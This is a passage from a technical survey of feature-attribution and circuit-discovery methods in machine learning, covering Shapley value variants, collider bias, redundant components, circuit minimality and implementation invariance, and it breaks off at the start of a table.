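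Two papers offer compromises. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* keeps the intervention but limits it to plausible inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each score into one part due to the model and another due to dependence between inputs. Users may prefer a simpler method. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every missing feature independently, although it produces even more impossible inputs.

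### When the question is about the world

A biologist who trains a model on gene measurements may care little about the model. If the measurements of two genes rise and fall together, the model may use one and not the other for no biological reason, and a score of zero for the unused gene could lead the biologist to overlook a good candidate for an experiment.

Chen and colleagues tested this with measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then predicted it with LASSO, which tends to keep one of a group of correlated inputs and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores identified more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores.

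However, interventional scores did about as well when the researchers switched the model to elastic net, a relative of LASSO that shares weight among correlated inputs. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So a scientist can spread credit when training the model and keep scores that describe what the model does. Spreading credit does not identify causes, though, since a gene that merely accompanies a causal one also gets a share.

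An auditor could use conditional scores to look for a sensitive feature that the developer left out but that can be inferred from the remaining inputs. A different model cannot replace this use. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it got a nonzero conditional score because it correlates with the inputs.

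### Suppressor variables

A model can also rely on an input that is unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose one microphone records a speaker and the traffic outside, and another records only the traffic. The best estimate of the speech is the first recording minus the second, x₁ − x₂. The second recording carries no information about the speech on its own, but subtracting it removes the traffic noise from the first. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

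The gradient with respect to x₂ is −1, and its interventional Shapley value is nonzero whenever the traffic is louder or quieter than average. Both scores describe the function correctly, but a high score doesn't imply that the input is related to the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reports that people often read scores this way. It also derives formulas for the scores that several methods give a suppressor, and finds that many of these methods cannot give it a score of zero when it is correlated with another input. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs usually doesn't solve this problem.

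*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) explains that a high score for a suspicious input may mean that the model bases its prediction on that input, or that it is removing the input's influence from other measurements. Someone using scores to find faults in a model therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether the model has a fault or is making a correction.

### Collider bias: breakfast and diabetes

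Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace suppression to a problem known as collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and learning its value can make those causes look related when they are not. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading follows

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose, so glucose is a collider. For a reading of 129, the formula gives these probabilities:

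| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 101 | 141 | 81% |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 15% |
| 80 | 117 | 157 | 0.7% |

A large breakfast can raise a patient's glucose reading without diabetes, so among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have the disease. A good model will use this. For a patient with a breakfast of 80 and a reading of 129, its prediction is 14.3 percentage points below the average of 15%, and conditional Shapley values assign −7.1 points each to breakfast and glucose. A careless reader might take the negative value for breakfast to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

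To fix this, Martin and Haufe score one feature while treating the others as if someone had set them by hand. If a doctor could set the patient's glucose to 129, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate would not help predict the disease. Breakfast therefore scores zero. Glucose keeps its −7.1, because the size of the breakfast still helps to interpret the reading. The scores now add up to only half the change in the prediction, so the method violates the efficiency axiom. The method does not also set the scored feature by hand, because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in this example and both would score zero.

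In a second artificial example, conditional scores made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes when the model also had two blood-sugar measurements. With the causal version, a high body mass index appeared to raise the risk, as expected. But the causal version requires a causal graph of the features, which is rarely available. It also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, so it is impractical for large problems in its current form.

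### Null importance: several meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that many of these disputes come from different definitions of an irrelevant input. They define each one precisely, for an input Xⱼ and an outcome Y:

- **Functional.** The model's output never depends on Xⱼ. This is the same as unread.
- **Marginal statistical.** Xⱼ alone carries no information about Y.
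- **Conditional statistical.** Xⱼ carries no information about Y beyond what the other inputs carry.
- **Risk-based.** The best model without Xⱼ predicts Y as well as the best model with it.
- **Causal.** Setting Xⱼ to a different value would not change the distribution of Y.

The copied input and the traffic recording get almost opposite results. For the copy, suppose that the outcome in the world is x₁ itself.

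| Meaning of "irrelevant" | Unread copy of x₁ | Traffic recording |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Marginal statistical | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Conditional statistical | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Risk-based | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Causal | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of the definitions agree under certain conditions. The functional and conditional definitions agree if the inputs fully determine the outcome, no input is fixed by the others, and some technical requirements hold. The conditional and risk-based definitions agree if the family of models is flexible enough to represent the true relationship and the error measure rewards predicting the whole distribution of outcomes. The marginal and causal definitions agree if someone assigns the input at random, as in a clinical trial.

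They can differ when the conditions fail, as simple cases show. If Y = X₁² and X₂ = X₁², then X₂ adds no information once X₁ is known, but removing X₂ makes a linear model's predictions worse because the model cannot compute the square from X₁. If X causes M, and M is the only direct cause of Y, then X adds no information about Y once M is known, yet changing X would change Y. If Y is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coin flips is heads, and 0 otherwise, then neither flip alone carries information about Y, but together they determine it. Scoring each input by itself would avoid collider bias, but it would miss both flips.

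To see how real methods behave, the researchers simulated ten mechanisms with 18 inputs each, of which 12 were pure noise. For each mechanism, they generated seven datasets each of 50, 500 and 5,000 cases. One mechanism closely matches the standard case, since it pairs each of the three inputs that determine the outcome with a near-copy that does not. Plain correlation credited the copies, but LASSO did not, and neither did knockoffs, a method that compares each input with an artificial substitute. In a mechanism where variables form chains ending in the outcome, a Shapley method based on prediction error credited the earlier variables, although they add nothing once the last one is known. Each result is right under some definition and wrong under another, so the simulations do not show that one method is better.

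The methods also disagreed on real data. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 362 ductal from 99 lobular tumours using 300 molecular measurements, and applied twelve methods to it. Integrated Gradients gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted tumour type changes sharply with it, but according to knockoffs, it added nothing to the other measurements. Conversely, LASSO and knockoffs gave high scores to one microRNA, a small regulatory molecule, although the prediction hardly changed with its level. The true causes are unknown, so the comparison does not show which measurements deserve a follow-up experiment.

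### A fairness audit

Whether a model passes a fairness audit can depend on which of these definitions the auditor uses. Suppose a test understates the ability of applicants from group B by 10 points. Half of all applicants belong to group B, and ability is distributed the same way in both groups. One employer ranks applicants by their test score. Another first adds 10 points to the scores of applicants from group B.

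| Model | Reads group? | Gap between equally able applicants | Interventional score of group, for a member of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | No | 10 points | 0 |
| Test score, plus 10 for group B | Yes | None | +5 |

An auditor relying on interventional scores would clear the model that disadvantages group B and question the one that corrects for the test. Conditional filling detects the disadvantage in the uncorrected model, where it gives membership of group B a score of −2.5. But it also gives the group input some credit in the corrected model, because the test score alone understates what that model outputs for members of B. Comparing the two groups' average outputs gives the right answer for both models.

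That comparison tests demographic parity, which requires decisions to be independent of the protected attribute, or, in Raskutti and colleagues' terms, the attribute to be marginally irrelevant to the decision. Equalized odds requires the attribute to be irrelevant among people with the same true outcome, and counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute would not change the distribution of decisions. Earlier impossibility results show that a model generally cannot satisfy all such criteria at once, so the auditor has to choose one before computing any scores.

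An attribute such as gender can sometimes legitimately affect a decision by one route but not by another. Frye, Rowat and Feige simulated a university that admits 62% of men and 38% of women, only because women apply more often to the more competitive department. In a second simulation, men at the university also recommend other men, but the data do not record these recommendations. The rates are then 64% and 36%. The admission rates alone hardly distinguish the two cases, and ordinary Shapley values give gender some credit in both.

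Frye, Rowat and Feige therefore change the order in which features join a coalition, so that department always comes before gender. Gender then gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. Its score, averaged over the data, is zero in the first simulation and clearly positive in the second. This modified Shapley value does not satisfy the symmetry axiom, and it works only if someone has decided that choice of department is a fair reason for unequal admission rates.

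Reversing the order answers a different question. On real census data, the researchers placed sex, age, race and native country before features that these might influence, such as occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional Shapley values, but in this order it had the largest score of any feature, because it got credit for what it reveals about the others. An auditor would use this order to find out whether sex affects predicted income by any route, and would put occupation first to find out whether sex matters among people in the same occupation.

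## Whether redundant contributors count, and how far to prune

Redundant contributors are each sufficient for the output, so none of them is necessary. An explanation that includes them all may run to hundreds of items, but excluding them all may leave no cause. Researchers have studied this problem most closely inside models, in their search for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name in a sentence.

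### What one intervention finds in an AND gate and an OR gate

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, break circuits down into three kinds of connection. In an AND gate, a component responds only if all its inputs are active. In an OR gate, any one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the component sums its inputs. Suppose each gate has two inputs, which equal 1 in a working run and 0 in a broken run:

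| Gate | Working run | One input removed | Both removed | Broken run with one input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing an input from the working run (noising) finds the inputs of an AND gate, as with A × B, and restoring one in the broken run (denoising) finds those of an OR gate, as with max(A, B). Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two searches must be equally strict. If noising uses a looser cutoff, it will also find some ADDER connections that denoising misses, and the comparison will label them AND.

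Most automatic methods for finding circuits only remove parts of the model. A greedy search tries the connections one at a time and permanently deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. At an OR gate, it deletes the first input it tries, because the other is enough. The remaining input is then essential and stays, so the search order determines which of two equal causes appears in the circuit.

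When both inputs to an OR gate are on, gradient estimates of the effect of removing each input find neither one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced a greedy method called ACDC, writes the gate as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. At x = y = 1, the expression inside ReLU is −1, so small changes to either input don't change the output. The researchers built a tiny transformer with such a gate, and none of the three search methods they tested found both inputs.

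Chen and colleagues found that in language models, OR gates typically join several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that a task needs. A search that only removes connections will therefore tend to leave out backups.

### Causes that single interventions miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this is a general weakness of the counterfactual theory of causation, on which most research into model internals relies. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Neither rock passes the but-for test, just as neither arsonist's match does. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

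Such coincidences are rare in everyday life, but Mueller expects them to be common in neural networks. Thousands of neurons feed each layer, and engineers can delete many of a model's weights without much loss in performance. Suppose two neurons are active, and either one alone can push a third almost to its maximum. Removing one hardly changes the third, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

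In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. The equivalent in a network is a component that suppresses a backup while it is active. Mueller writes that single removals would find the first component and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup doesn't fully replace the lost effect. If Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, stopping Suzy doesn't change the outcome, and the test misses both throws.

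Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many candidates. Mueller replies that a model may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would bias the results instead of being random. The second objection is that effects in a network are matters of degree, so a partial cause is still detected. Mueller replies that researchers usually apply a cutoff afterwards, which turns the degrees back into a yes or no.

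The second objection still has some force. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes usually add up, so each one can be measured.

Later evidence suggests that redundancy grows with size and training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) followed simple abilities, such as copying, through the training of several models. Shortly after an ability appeared, removing one identified part of its circuit left a median of 5% of the ability, while removing a randomly chosen head left at least 99%. By the end of training, no single head in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters met the study's criterion. The smallest group of heads that had to be removed together to destroy the ability had grown from one or two to three. This result doesn't show whether the heads all act at once or some are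 backups that act only after a removal.

Reports of redundancy need checking against the gate table. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports redundancy among features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, because removing several features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. But at an OR gate with both inputs on, removing either input alone has no effect and removing both turns the output off, so the joint effect is larger than the sum. An AND gate produces a ratio below 1, since removing either input already turns the output off. The features may overlap in what they represent, but the ratio is not evidence that any of them is spare.

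The direct remedy is to test components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller recommends a search that takes less computation. It removes components and also artificially activates inactive ones, and keeps a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

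### How much later layers compensate

Wang and colleagues had already noticed backups in 2022, when they removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small and other heads began to copy the name. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

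In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since removing a layer can also damage the layers that rely on it. After the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top token lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer there that directly adds 1 to the logit would have a total effect of only about 0.3.

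Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, taught models to build backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from layers to single heads. They define

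self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

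Part of the effect has nothing to do with backups. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too, and everything else in the vector counts for more. If no other component responds,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

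If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they present the figure as a rough guide.

They think self-repair is mostly not a problem when searching for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would still stand out with lower scores. The risk of missing a component is greater when it is borderline, or when the task is narrow and other components compensate for it completely.

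### Backups and counterweights

Two studies from 2026 disagree about what compensation is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) attributes it to dormant backup components. It removes the known main components, then ranks each remaining one by how much more its removal matters than it did in the intact model. In GPT-2 small's name task, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the documented backup heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.665. Holding the selected heads at fixed values, so that they could not respond to the removal, sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name.

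Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensating components are already working in the intact model, against the answer. They asked four models whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they changed their signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 the values from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 the midpoint. A later component's contribution to the verdict then follows a straight line:

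E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here, own is what the component contributes when the core neurons carry no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to them. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the intact model, which opposes the answer, and +0.5 at λ = 0, which supports it. A researcher who compares only these two runs may conclude that a backup has switched on, although γ is the same in both.

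Of the 81 later components the core neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, although Rushing and Nanda had attributed much of self-repair to it. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

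This is good evidence that many apparent backups are counterweights, but it doesn't cover all of them. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. The line holds only within the normal range of the core neurons' values, and three of the ten heads in the name task did not fit it.

A counterweight lowers the answer's score, so it is neither idle nor redundant and should receive a negative attribution score. A dormant backup is inactive because it contributed nothing to this output.

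McGrath and colleagues asked whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the circuit that compensates for its loss, and they suggested using Halpern's work on actual causation to answer this. Halpern's definition allows the dormant backup to be held at its actual value of zero. Removing the main component then changes the output, so the main component is a cause by itself and the backup is not. If two redundant components both acted, only the pair is a cause and each component is part of it, as with the arsonists' matches.

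Redundant components should count as contributors to the output only if they were active in the run. But a researcher who wants to delete an ability from a model has to find the inactive ones too, because an inactive backup could restore the ability.

### Why dependence does not chain

Even if a model's output depends on B and B depends on A, A may not be a cause of the output. Researchers often explain a circuit by tracing these dependencies backwards, so they can misidentify causes. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

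Let A be 1 if the boulder rolls, B be 1 if the hiker ducks and C be 1 if the hiker lives. Then

C = 1 − A × (1 − B), with B = A.

With the boulder rolling, changing B from 1 to 0 changes C from 1 to 0. But changing A also changes B, and C stays at 1 because the boulder both creates the danger and prompts the escape. An attention head can have this double role if it directly lowers the right answer's logit but also triggers a later neuron that raises that logit by the same amount.

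Mueller cites a condition from Halpern under which dependence does turn out to be transitive, which is met if every path from A to C passes through B and A can bring about every value B can take. Single neurons and heads seldom meet this condition, since information can flow around them. The whole vector passed from one layer to the next could serve as such a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as one component.

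The failure of chaining creates a practical problem, which Mueller illustrates with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had traced how it continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit contained a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. They had kept only components whose removal changed the final output, so nothing in the circuit led into this feature, and the circuit didn't show how the model computed it.

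Mueller repeated the search with the activation of the layer-3 feature as the output metric. The new graph contained features that respond to particular numbers in layer 0, to series of numbers in layer 1, and to increasing series in layer 2. A second path ran from features for commas to features for commas inside lists of numbers. The first search had left out these features, although they help explain how the model recognises a sequence.

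The new graph also contained features for citations with a bracketed number. These affected the succession feature, but probably only because the sampled text contained many citations. A search that keeps every local effect will pick up many such parts at each step backwards until the graph is unreadable. Mueller recommends keeping some local causes, using more varied text to filter out accidental ones, and testing the result on a different kind of text. How many to keep depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to prune or edit a model can limit the circuit to parts that change the output, while someone who wants to predict its behaviour on new inputs also needs some of the others.

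### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a circuit C in a model M. Let F be the average output metric over a set of prompts, and let C∖K mean the circuit with the components in K knocked out.

- **Faithfulness.** |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit alone does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness.** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K inside C. The circuit and the model still agree after the same damage to both.
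- **Minimality.** For every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each component matters in at least one damaged version of the circuit.

At an OR gate, a circuit with only one of the two inputs is faithful, because one is enough, but it is not complete. If that input is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0, while the model still has the other input and outputs 1. A circuit with both inputs is complete, and it also passes the minimality test, since each input matters once the other is removed. These conditions therefore count redundant components, including silent backups, as part of the explanation.

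Checking every subset K is rarely possible. The 26 heads of the name circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested samples of them. On the same task, adding the heads that *Conditional Co-Ablation* selected reduced one circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

Many researchers now use simpler tests. For completeness, they remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the task fails. For minimality, they often report |C|/|M|, the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains every input of each OR and ADDER gate but only one input of each AND gate. These two circuits parallel the minimal sufficient and minimal contrastive sets of formal logic, respectively. A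 search for the smallest faithful circuit therefore discards redundant causes, even those that were active.

### Pruning with guarantees

Even for faithfulness alone, "minimal" can have several meanings, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their example combines six components with XOR (⊕), which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

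| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | Component 1 |

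Testing one component at a time is not enough, because components 1, 2 and 3 would each seem necessary. For example, removing only component 2 leaves component 3 with nothing to cancel it. But removing components 2 and 3 together has no effect, and component 1 is sufficient.

A greedy search that passes once through the components always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. XOR violates monotonicity, and counterweights may too, because adding one to a circuit can lower the score of the right answer. Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity with a stricter definition of faithfulness. They require the circuit to match the model for every input in a continuous region and for every value that the excluded components could take there, including mixtures of values from different inputs.

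The methods were tested on small image classifiers. When a search checked only sample inputs, the circuits it found held for the whole surrounding region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the search used a program that proves agreement over the region, the figure was 100%, and the circuits were slightly larger. On handwritten digits, for example, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6. But finding a circuit with the proof program took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second using samples. Current verification tools are far from able to do this for large language models.

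A model can have more than one subset-minimal circuit, and these circuits may share no components. In the XOR example, components 2 and 4 form one and component 1 forms another.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same ambiguity in language models. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to repeat a token that had followed the same five tokens earlier in the prompt. For each model, they varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and repeated each extraction three times.

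Circuits for rare and common tokens differed mostly because the search itself varied. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency groups shared on average 37% of the connections found in either, while two extractions from the same group shared only 39%. The differences also had little to do with the tokens. Adding the connections that ACDC had selected for one group to a core common to all groups improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

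When connections could replace one another, small differences in the prompts changed which ones ACDC kept. A connection's absence from one extracted circuit is therefore weak evidence that it was idle. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit, but it can drop an entire group of interchangeable connections if each run keeps a different one.

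The way researchers test a circuit can hide the problem. Some tests keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, not just the ones the search selected, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in one study. The study covers small models and mainly one copying task, but the same tests did detect a difference in models trained to follow two separate rules.

### Making the circuit smaller by training

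*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the model instead of improving the search. It removes the connections with the lowest attribution scores, then trains a small set of added weights until the reduced model matches the original model's outputs. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points of the full model's and prediction error on ordinary text rises by no more than 5%. Then it makes another cut.

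For the name task in GPT-2 small, searching the unchanged model gave a circuit with 61 attention heads. It included 25 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described and 36 with no published role. After condensation, the circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which had a published role.

| Circuit | Heads | With a published role | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the unchanged model | 61 | 25 | 36 |
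| Condensed model | 24 | 17 | 7 |

The 36 heads were not necessarily idle. Wang and colleagues described the main heads for the task and did not claim to list every contributor, so some of the 36 may make small real contributions. Still, the tests of individual connections suggest that the larger circuits contain many more connections than they need. Across all the tasks and models, the median unchanged circuit had no connection whose removal alone lowered accuracy by five points or more. Either redundancy or many small contributions that add up would produce this result.

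Condensed circuits can be small enough to test every subset. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits with up to 13 connections and found no smaller faithful subset in 11 of them. In the worst case, the method had kept 12 connections where 3 were enough. In all 48 runs where connections were tested in pairs, some depended on each other, even in the smallest circuits.

The disadvantage is that training can remove the redundancy a researcher wants to study. The condensed name circuit kept the three main name movers but lost three of the eight backup heads. It shows that 24 heads can do the task in the adapted model, but the other 37 may still have contributed in the original. The condensed model chose the same answer as the original in a median of 96.5% of test cases. This is evidence that it imitates the original's outputs, but weaker evidence about which parts of the original produced them.

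### What attribution graphs discard

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic deal with chaining differently in the pruned graphs of *Circuit Tracing*, which they call attribution graphs and draw for one prompt at a time. They take the absolute value of every edge, which is a direct effect between two features, and divide it by the total for the node it enters, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

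B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. A node's score is its total influence on the likely output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. By default, the method keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains.

Suppose feature X adds 3 to the output's logit and feature Y subtracts 1. Their shares of the total absolute effect are 0.75 and 0.25. X receives equal effects from two earlier features, P and Q, while Y receives all of its input from Q. P then has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and Q has 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. If these four are the only features, their influence totals 2, and the 80% cutoff is 1.6. The method keeps X, Q and P, whose influence adds up to 1.75, and discards Y, the only feature that lowered the output.

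The method multiplies shares along each path, so it treats influence as transitive. A graph of the hiker's survival would keep the boulder, because taking absolute values prevents the danger and the escape from cancelling. This helps explain how a later feature arose, and it would probably have preserved the number detectors that fed Pythia's succession feature. But removing a node with a high influence score might not change the output.

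Redundant features that are active each get a share of the influence. But if 40 interchangeable features feed the output equally, each gets 1/40, and a cutoff of 80% keeps 32 and drops 8 that contributed just as much. A dormant backup has no active feature, so it never enters the graph. Leaving it out is right for explaining one output, but someone who used the graph to decide what to delete from the model would miss the backup.

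## Whether the route inside the model should decide

The bank that checks gender first and the bank that checks credit first make the same decision on every applicant, but only the second looks at Alice's credit. Researchers disagree about whether two such models should get the same attribution scores. They also disagree about interventions on a model's internal state, because an intervention can send information along a route that the model never uses otherwise.

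### Why equal outputs should mean equal scores

Sundararajan and colleagues made implementation invariance an axiom because the definition of attribution does not refer to a network's internal workings. A network often has more weights than its function needs, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function. An applicant's attribution scores should not depend on the starting point.

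Engineers also rearrange networks after training. Many image classifiers have a convolution, which applies small filters across the image, followed by a layer that rescales the result. Software can merge the two layers without changing any output. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) cites such pairs as one reason why layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give the same input different scores in networks that compute the same function. A developer could exploit this by rearranging layers until a sensitive input got a low score, and an auditor who compared outputs before and after the change would find no difference.

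Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks differ only in when they subtract the 1, and their outputs always match. At (3, 1), both output 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. If LRP assigns no relevance to the constant, it gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients for f, but 2 and −1 for g.

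### Why the route might matter

On the opposing view, a cause must be part of the process that produced the output. The bank that checks gender first never opened Alice's credit file, so her bad credit can't have caused that bank to reject her. A method that satisfies implementation invariance must treat the two banks alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Halpern's definition separates them, but only after the analyst adds an internal variable for a failed check. The difference also matters in practice, because if the credit bureau goes offline, the first bank can still reject Alice, while the second cannot reach a decision.

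*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives a similar example for modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. One system stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers in a lookup table. Another applies a single rule to every pair. Both answer every question correctly and with the same confidence. But changing one stored answer need not affect any other, whereas changing the shared rule affects many answers. The paper counts the independent small changes to the predictions that each mechanism allows. With p = 7, the lookup table allows 294 (6 for each of the 49 pairs), and the shared rule allows 6 in total. Someone who wants to edit the system needs to know which mechanism it has, and can't learn this from its outputs.

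Language models give a further reason to look inside. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), they have too many possible prompts to enumerate. Testing therefore cannot confirm that two separately trained language models compute the same function, so in practice the axiom applies mainly to rewritten versions of one model.

The opposing view is weak because a network's route has no single description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has one trivial explanation, the complete trace of its computation on the input. The trace proves that the network gives this output, but it is too long to be useful. Any shorter description leaves something out, and different omissions can produce different accounts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks trained to compute XOR and found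 many subnetworks that each computed it perfectly, with several valid interpretations of each subnetwork. Two analysts could therefore describe different routes for the same run, and both descriptions could pass every test.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical or numerical implementation of that algorithm. The order of the bank's checks is part of the algorithm, while merging two layers changes only the implementation. An attribution method could reasonably respond to the order of the checks and ignore the merge. Implementation invariance, despite its name, forbids a method from responding to either.

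### Three numbers multiplied in two orders

An example from *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* makes it hard to defend LRP's violation of the axiom by saying that its scores follow the process that ran. The function is y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), so the output is 24. For a product of two factors, the LRP rule gives half of the relevance to each.

If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, its last step is 6 × 4, so x₃ (the 4) receives 12, and x₁ and x₂ split the other 12. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, its last step is 2 × 12, and x₁ receives 12 instead.

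| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
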